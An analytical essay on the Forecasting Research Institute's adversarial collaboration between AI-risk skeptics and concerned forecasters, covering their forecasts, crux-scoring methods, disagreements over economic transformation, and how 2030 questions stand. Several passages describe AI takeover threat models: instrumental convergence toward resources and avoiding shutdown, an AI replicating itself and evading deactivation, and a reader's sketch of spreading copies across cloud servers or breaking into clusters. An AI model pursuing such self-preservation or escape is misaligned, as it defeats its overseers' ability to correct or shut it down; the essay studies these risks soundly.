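# Transformative or normal technology: what divided the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI risk collaboration

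## How did the study work, and how far apart did the two groups stay?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people predict the future and how accurate their predictions are. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity, eleven worried and eleven skeptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and a journal version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. One reading of the results is that the worried group expected AI to transform the world within decades, while the skeptics expected it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Whether the data support this reading depends a good deal on who took part and how FRI measured disagreement.

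The dispute had surfaced a year earlier in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

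The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser AI catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every kind of extinction risk, but the gap was by far the widest for AI. The 6% and 1% figures sometimes quoted are for extinction from any cause. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cites them correctly at first but later attributes them to AI. Months of argument did not move either side much. The experts' greater pessimism did not come with obviously better or worse foresight, since the two groups scored about equally on the short-term questions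 in FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair hearing. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb it. The 2023 project was partly a response to that complaint.

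### Recruitment and procedure

FRI used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often under a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Participants in such projects rarely switch sides. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. FRI's participants also had little new evidence to argue over, because the events in question lay years or decades ahead.

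For the skeptic group, FRI picked eleven people from the tournament who had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, had written good rationales and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the first names, and FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Several members of this group had strong public forecasting records.

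The funder's staff also recommended the skeptics' preparatory reading, which included Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*. An expert from the foundation took questions from the skeptics, as did experts from DeepMind and a British government research agency. These arrangements don't appear to have favored the skeptics' side and, if anything, gave the case for concern its best chance.

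Everyone forecast the same main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This strict definition excludes a disaster that killed most people but from which humanity recovered within a few centuries.

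The work lasted eight weeks. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week; the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

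The staff and participants came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about whether something would happen by 2030. Every two weeks FRI turned the best eleven or so into forecasting questions, 33 in all. People spent about ten minutes on each of these, and four questions got about an hour each.

### Where the forecasts ended

The groups began far apart and stayed there.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
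|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, but that may overstate the change. The skeptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and one only corrected a typing error.

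In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI in the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Another had found a less bleak historical record of what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and a fifth gave no reason. Only the sixth, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the project's discussions, which had made it seem more likely that an AI could take control without humanity dying out.

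The fall in the median from 25% to 20% reflects one participant's revision. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list show the same person in sixth place at the start and at the end. That participant said they lowered their forecast because people had begun to take the risk surprisingly seriously, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

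The gap also remained under a less strict definition. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic's forecast rose to 1%, while the median concerned participant's was 32%. The closest members of the two groups nearly agreed, with the least worried member of the concerned group finishing at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic at 2%.

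### Did they understand each other?

To check whether the two groups were talking past one another, FRI asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the ones its opponents gave for that view.

The lists match fairly well. The concerned group reproduced the skeptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that AI was progressing fast, that past frequencies are a poor guide to unprecedented events, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They also reported the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents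 with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

Each group's version of the other's case has a gap, though. The skeptics' version of the concerned case omits the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out under the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. That argument matters because it reverses the skeptics' main one. The concerned group's version of the skeptic case omits the claim that 2100 is too soon, although one concerned participant named the delay in building AI into the economy as the skeptics' most helpful point.

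Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match between the lists themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said, without being asked, that it had not. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

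Karger was firmer when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. He thought readers could reject the misunderstanding theory, and said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had failed. That is true, but the study also provides no evidence that 1,000 hours would have failed, and the median concerned participant worked for well under 50 hours.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a later survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Some 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, though the abstract gives the share who had heard of it at all as just 21%, which is inconsistent with that figure. On this evidence alone, ignorance might explain a lot of skepticism.

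Lack of exposure to the subject might explain skepticism among AI experts in general. But only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation could also easily arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. FRI's eleven skeptics had done the reading, questioned the experts and spent a median of 80 hours on the problem, and their median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points, so lack of exposure may not explain their skepticism.

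### How to measure a crux

If the two sides understood each other, the next step was to look for a still-unknown fact that their disagreement might depend on. FRI used two measures to score its candidate questions.

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. Each participant estimated the probability of the catastrophe (U), the probability of the candidate crux (C), and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does not happen can be calculated from these, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities that C does and does not happen, must average to the original forecast for U.

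To measure the size of a change, FRI used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new forecast *a* and an old forecast *b* it is

KL(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

with logarithms to base 10. The VOI is then the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)).

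Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the forecaster would go up to 28%. If it does not, the forecast must fall to 15.7%. The first change has a divergence of about 0.0080 and the second about 0.0027, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

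The crux's value of 0.0045 is easier to interpret when compared with that of a perfect question, one whose answer reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a perfect question would be worth 0.217, so this crux has 2.08% of the maximum value. That is about as good as the questions that ranked near the top for the concerned group.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a skeptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance that the AI-driven cyberattacks described in one question will occur. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they do, so the question has zero value of information (VOI) for her.

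FRI used logarithms because it thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. Even so, a person who is nearly certain has little left to learn. The perfect question scores about 0.24 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, so comparisons between the groups need the percentage of the maximum as well as the raw score. A skeptic at 0.1% also cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later ending up above 1%, since that alone would push today's forecast over 0.1%. One skeptic noticed a version of this during the project. This person guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, concluded that the current forecast must be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

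The second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI measured disagreement by adding the KL divergences between their forecasts in both directions. Since the two people may also differ over how likely C is, FRI used the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and Bob at 1%. Both would say 60% if AGI arrived. If it did not, Alice would still say 60%, while Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their present disagreement is 0.91 + 0.37 = 1.28. With AGI it vanishes, and without AGI it grows to about 1.53. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. That gives

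VOD = 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53) ≈ 0.52.

The AGI question is an excellent crux for this pair, and FRI calls questions like it convergent. Unlike VOI, VOD can fall below zero. This happens when the answer to a question is likely to drive two people further apart, and FRI calls such questions divergent.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Each side had only eleven people, and FRI picked them because they disagreed. Their starting medians differed by a factor of 250, compared with a factor of about eight for extinction in the 2022 tournament. Because FRI selected for disagreement, the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

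The rankings of cruxes are even less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them by repeatedly drawing random groups of eleven from the real participants. For the concerned group, two questions stayed near the top: whether world output will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and whether prominent safety researchers will halve their own estimates of the risk. The rankings below those two were noisier. For the skeptics, even the leading question, on whether superforecasters will grow more worried, ranked above each other question in only about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

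Most of the evidence that some people are good at forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, while the main question here runs to 2100. Conditional forecasts, of the form "if this happens, I will believe that", have hardly any track record, and the ones in this study varied widely. Concerned participants forecast how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, with individual answers in the longer exercise ranging from 6% to 90%. Participants could also take "if this happens" to be about either what the event would cause or what it would reveal about the world of 2030. Most seem to have meant the second, so a forecaster who grows more worried on hearing of a new AI regulation doesn't necessarily think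 the regulation is harmful.

The study also provided a small test of whether people can predict what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but within the same two months, three of them lowered those forecasts because governments and the public had started to pay attention.

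## Did they disagree about how much AI will change the world?

The two groups disagreed widely about economic growth. FRI had everyone spend about an hour forecasting whether, in some year by 2070, inflation-adjusted global GDP will exceed its previous record by more than 15%, a test that excludes mere rebounds from a slump. An economy growing 15% a year would double in about five years. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, with individual answers from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, with answers from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the two groups' ranges didn't overlap.

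FRI also asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with an advantage over humans at least as large as the one humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, and the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was only 20%, despite its early median date for the change.

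Rosenberg and colleagues added a survey of possible outcomes by 2100 at a participant's suggestion. Well-being here means life satisfaction in the median country on a scale of 0 to 10, which was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
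| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
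| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the groups disagreed about the size of the change, because neither involves disaster. The concerned group thought the most likely outcome was a world much happier than today's, while the skeptics thought it was one in which powerful AI is in use and life satisfaction is somewhere in a range that includes today's level. Karger drew a similar conclusion when he told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group thought AI might be terrible, but expected things to go very well if it wasn't.

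### Powerful AI, slow change

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics.

FRI looked in the skeptics' written rationales and held three follow-up calls to find out why they expected such AI by 2100 yet human dominance until 2450. Some skeptics thought the last 5% of domains would matter a great deal. They compared it to self-driving cars, which still needed humans for years after the first impressive demonstrations because of the many rare situations they had to handle. Others pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find abstract reasoning easier than the movement and perception that come naturally to people. They argued that an AI without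 good robots would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Two skeptics doubted that AI could learn enough from text and said they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as humans do.

Two skeptics also pointed to the delay between inventing something and using it. Ash (all the names are FRI's aliases) argued that people adopt a completely new function more slowly than forecasters expect, and that anything AI invents will face the same delay. Blake added that old technologies persist because people are attached to them. The skeptics gave a 20.4% probability to an outcome in which powerful AI exists but never comes into wide use. That only partly fits this argument, because the outcome covers deliberate human restraint as well as high costs.

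Rosenberg and colleagues also list futures to which skeptics tended to give more weight, including one in which AI remains more of a tool than an agent and affects the world much as the internet has. That future is the closest the study's analysis comes to the idea of AI as a "normal technology", a label that Narayanan and Kapoor introduced two years after the participants finished. The Industrial Revolution appears in the analysis only as one of several historical comparisons that participants raised, alongside the Y2K scare. FRI itself contrasted skeptics who assumed that the world usually changes slowly with concerned participants who started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Karger first described this contrast to Rodriguez and Harris as continuous against discontinuous change, then decided that slow-moving and fast-moving were better words.

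The Forecasting Research Institute called its explanation for the gap between the two dates preliminary and listed the gap among its open questions. Karger suspected that the two groups might have pictured different things when they agreed on "95% of domains". Slow adoption is compatible with high risk. Vincent, a concerned participant whose forecasts imply about a 30% chance of catastrophe, thought that putting AI systems to work would take a long time and that growth might stay gradual even as AI approached very dangerous capabilities.

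### Would agreement about growth bring agreement about risk?

The groups remained far apart on risk even when both assumed high growth, so their different expectations about growth don't explain most of that disagreement. Given growth above 15%, the median forecasts of existential catastrophe were 26% for the concerned group and 0.5% for the skeptics. Without growth that high, they were 19.75% and 0.10%.

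Another test is to swap the two groups' growth forecasts and leave everything else alone. A skeptic with the median conditional forecasts who accepted the concerned group's 43% would put catastrophe at

0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.10% ≈ 0.27%,

up from 0.11%. A concerned participant who accepted the skeptics' 2% would arrive at

0.02 × 26% + 0.98 × 19.75% ≈ 19.9%,

down from 22.4%. These are rough figures, since the medians come from different people, but they suggest that full agreement about growth would still leave the groups about 20 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated the value of information (VOI) of each question for one group using the other group's probabilities. For the median skeptic, the growth question's VOI rose about thirtyfold, to 0.000015, which is still less than 0.5% of the maximum for someone who puts catastrophe at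 0.1%.

The growth question had the highest VOI of any question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum, but its members disagreed about what the answer would mean. Five thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and six thought less likely. Among the skeptics, five said more likely, two said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Flint, one of those four, expected any extinction to come from badly misaligned AI and could not see what growth had to do with it.

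Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, reasoning that AI able to transform an economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world. Stella, also in the concerned group, put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without. The rules exclude output from AI that is not under human control, so Stella reasoned that growth on this scale would mean people had learned to control extremely capable systems. A catastrophe would then require some later system to defeat the methods that had worked on earlier ones. Xander would also be less worried if the growth happened, because humanity would have survived a year in which superintelligent AI almost certainly existed.

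This split helps explain why the question is divergent, with a median value of discrimination (VOD) of −0.03. For example, a skeptic might give the growth a 2% chance and put catastrophe at 0.1% whether or not it happens. FRI's method pools this skeptic's odds on growth with Stella's, which gives about 13%. Most of the weight therefore falls on a future without the growth, where Stella's forecast rises from about 10% to 19.8%, further from the skeptic's. The VOD for the pair is about −0.21. For the same skeptic and Vincent, whose forecast would fall from about 30% to 13.9% without the growth, the VOD is about +0.33. Six concerned participants leaned Stella's way and five leaned Vincent's, so one or two changes of mind might have made the question convergent. I don't read the negative score as evidence that growth is irrelevant to risk.

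The same rule about human control makes the growth question an imperfect test of how much AI will change the world. The answer would be "no" if an AI escaped control and then expanded production enormously, or if AI killed everyone before any boom. The future without growth therefore includes both a century in which AI changes little and some of the concerned group's worst scenarios, so their 19.75% is not a forecast for a world of slow change. Agreement about AI's effects in general might narrow the gap more than the swapped forecasts suggest. A fairer question would count all output, regardless of who or what controlled the AI.

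Across all 22 participants, forecasts of growth and of catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72, the fourth highest of any question. This doesn't by itself show that views on growth explain the disagreement about catastrophe, because FRI picked the two groups for their opposite views on risk. If the groups also differ on growth, pooling them produces a strong correlation even when the two forecasts are unrelated within each group. Stella and Vincent don't fit the pattern, since Stella thought the growth was more likely than Vincent did (52% against 35%) but catastrophe much less likely.

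### Goals, survival and society's response

Rosenberg and colleagues found that, besides the speed of AI progress, most of the written argument concerned whether AI would acquire goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The outcome survey helps test whether doubts about AI's power explain the disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast was about 18 times the skeptics' for extinction caused by humans using AI, where humans supply the motive, and about 800 times the skeptics' for extinction caused intentionally by AI. Both routes involve powerful AI, so doubts about its power alone would probably have lowered the skeptics' forecasts by more similar factors. Some of the difference may still be about power, since an AI acting alone may need to be more capable than one helping a human with a weapon.

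The skeptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Several added that deception and violence have serious downsides, and one expected systems trained on human data to absorb human values. The concerned group replied that instrumental convergence could arise even in an AI with a limited goal. Stella pointed out that a system can copy human behavior in training without copying the mental processes behind it, and may then act very differently in a new situation.

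The difficulty of killing everyone clearly explains part of the gap. Skeptics mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town reachable only by air or sea, and the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. The two sides' medians were only a factor of five apart on a disaster that kills more than half of humanity but not everyone. Pascal, a concerned participant, doubted that remote places would stay remote. In Pascal's scenario, AI first drives growth from 15% a year to more than 100%, which leaves few people out of reach. Whether anyone could survive then depends on how much AI has changed the world, so it is hard to treat the disputes about survival and transformation as rival explanations.

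Skeptics expected developers to build in safeguards and governments to regulate AI. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to early harm. Concerned participants cited the world's record on nuclear weapons and climate change, and noted that regulation usually follows an accident. Still, their median forecast was an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, compared with the skeptics' 10%. They doubted that such measures would be enough.

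### Theory against precedent

A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, suggests that little of the disagreement depends on any particular fact about AI. Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how those views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to countless possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans would survive in nearly all of those possibilities.

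Teshi, also in the concerned group, attributed the pattern to the argument each side favored. The skeptics list many conditions that must all hold for extinction, multiply their probabilities, and get a small number, while the concerned group does the same for survival. Neither calculation shows which outcome should be the default.

Rosenberg and colleagues see a difference in worldview here, with the concerned group more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments and the skeptics more willing to trust precedent. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reasonably objected that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why history is a poor guide. The concerned group may therefore have argued as it did because of its conclusion, not because it generally prefers theory. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future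 more reliable. FRI would have to watch the same people argue about another subject to find out whether the difference is general, and it has listed that as future research.

The 2022 tournament provides a little evidence from outside the AI debate. People who gave high forecasts for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high forecasts for the others, which could reflect a broad belief that the world is fragile. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that some forecasters might instead have expected AI to raise the risks from biology and nuclear weapons.

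### A dispute about timing

James said they would view the risk substantially differently for the 22nd century or later. FRI tested this idea by asking about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the population falling by more than half, or well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the first severe harm occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
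| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The forecasts in the last row imply a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the skeptics. Rodriguez took this to mean that the skeptics were not confident things would go well and just thought they would take longer to go badly. That reading fits the skeptics' expectation of slow change, and it would mean the two groups disagreed largely about timing.

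But FRI changed both the period and the kind of harm at once. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. Including the broader set of harms with the same deadline reduced the ratio to less than five, and extending the period reduced it to 1.3, so most of the narrowing in the ratio came from the broader definition. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widened the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period cut it to 10.

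The two groups also had different harms in mind. The skeptics' forecasts for low well-being before 2100 total 6.5%, while their forecasts for the three kinds of extinction total less than 0.1%. FRI asked only about the whole set of harms for the later centuries, so the skeptics' forecasts of 12% and 20% could reflect later extinction or several hundred years of misery.

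## Which questions were meant to change minds by 2030, and how are they turning out?

The disagreement could take a thousand years to settle, so FRI had its participants look for earlier signs of who was right. All the questions they forecast, except the growth question, resolve by the end of 2030. One of them, the replication question, is whether METR or a similar group will conclude that leading AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a research group that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities.

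The table shows the questions each group expected to learn most from, with the replication question listed for both. All figures are group medians. The last column gives each question's value as a share of the value of a perfect question.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
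| Concerned | Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Replication question | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| Skeptics | The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Skeptics | Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
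| Skeptics | Replication question | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |

Each group's leading question is whether people like themselves will change their minds. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds by 2030, good evidence must have turned up. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to follow their peers blindly.

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own forecasts if those researchers halved theirs. This makes the question the most divergent in the study. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their forecasts and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their forecasts, so the gap between Riley and Claire is more likely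 to widen.

The rest of the lists differ because the groups were unsure about different things. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be too hard, so a technology able to do it would weaken one of their main objections. The median concerned forecast is 25% with or without such a technology, perhaps because that group already assumed an advanced AI would find a way to kill everyone. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts chosen by the concerned side would agree on a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Such a solution would lower the median concerned forecast to 2% and leave the median skeptic's at 0.10%.

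Rosenberg and colleagues find no other overlap between the two lists of top questions, but they ranked the questions by raw VOI. The replication question is eighth for the skeptics on that measure, but second when VOI is calculated as a share of the maximum. The order is uncertain with eleven people in a group, but the replication question could reasonably be on both lists.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the skeptics 10%. Growth that fast would leave the typical member of either group as worried as before, though it might seem a good way to tell a transformative technology from a normal one. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, and many did not find 4% surprising, since the US economy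 grew that fast in the late 1990s.

The groups' medians were further apart on mandatory testing of AI systems than on any other question, yet the answer would not change the median member's mind in either group. Participants spent only ten minutes on the question and explained little. A testing rule could mean that governments are coping with AI, or that AI has become alarming enough to force them to act, and for some forecasters the two may cancel out.

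### Working through the replication question

Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the replication question, in either its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best convergent crux resolving by 2030. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the replication question's effect with Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking.

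| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement, as KL divergence | | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a pooled probability of 22.17% for "yes". Their expected disagreement after the answer is then

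0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466,

which is 5.35% less than the present 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report an expected gap of 21.48. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a slightly different figure:

0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.66.

On either figure, the best near-term question in the study should bring this pair only about one percentage point closer.

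All of that convergence comes from a "no", which would narrow the gap by reassuring Yael. If METR did find these abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise by far more points than Blake's, and the gap would widen to about 30 points.

Even the expected narrowing depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. At Yael's 31.5%, the two possible gaps average 22.7 points, the same as the pair's starting gap. Blake's lower estimate reduces the pooled probability and so gives more weight to a "no", the reassuring outcome, which would leave a smaller gap. In effect, the calculation allows for the possibility that Yael may have overestimated what AI will be able to do by 2030.

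The groups as a whole show a similar pattern. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, but the skeptics gave it only a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little from the question. The concerned group thought a "yes" was more likely. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI for this question using the concerned group's probabilities, it rose about 120-fold.

Members of the concerned group disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Xander's estimate of the risk would rise by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would be a bit less worried because evaluators would have done their job well enough to catch these abilities by 2030.

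The wording is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what "avoiding being deactivated" requires. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that if one copy is deleted, the others replace it, or it could mean breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there in a decentralized way. The reader thought the second would be much harder for leading models than the rest of the test, because they are designed for specialized hardware, and compared it to work that would take a team of human engineers.

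FRI's rules leave the standard of effectiveness to the evaluators and accept tests that closely simulate real conditions, so two competent groups could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The question could also resolve "no" because nobody ran or published the right test, which would be a poor reason for Yael to worry less.

### Where the questions stand in December 2026

In the table below, "met" means that events fit the wording, "arguably met" means that a fair judge could go either way, and "open" means that the answer still depends on what happens before the deadline.

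| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | Met, though the rules call for a panel's ruling |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | Arguably met |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguably met |
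| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions | 33% | 19% | Open; the contest takes place in 2030 |
| US regulation requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Open |
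| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Open; depends on a 2030 survey |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Open |

The mathematics question has the clearest answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is on Hilbert's list and, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several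 proof-checking programs.

Under FRI's wording, a panel at Open Philanthropy must judge that someone found the "key pieces" of the solution by prompting an AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, which began with an easier case and moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says that a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. That seems enough, since the wording doesn't require the AI to work alone. Williams mentions that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September, so the question may have been settled two months earlier.

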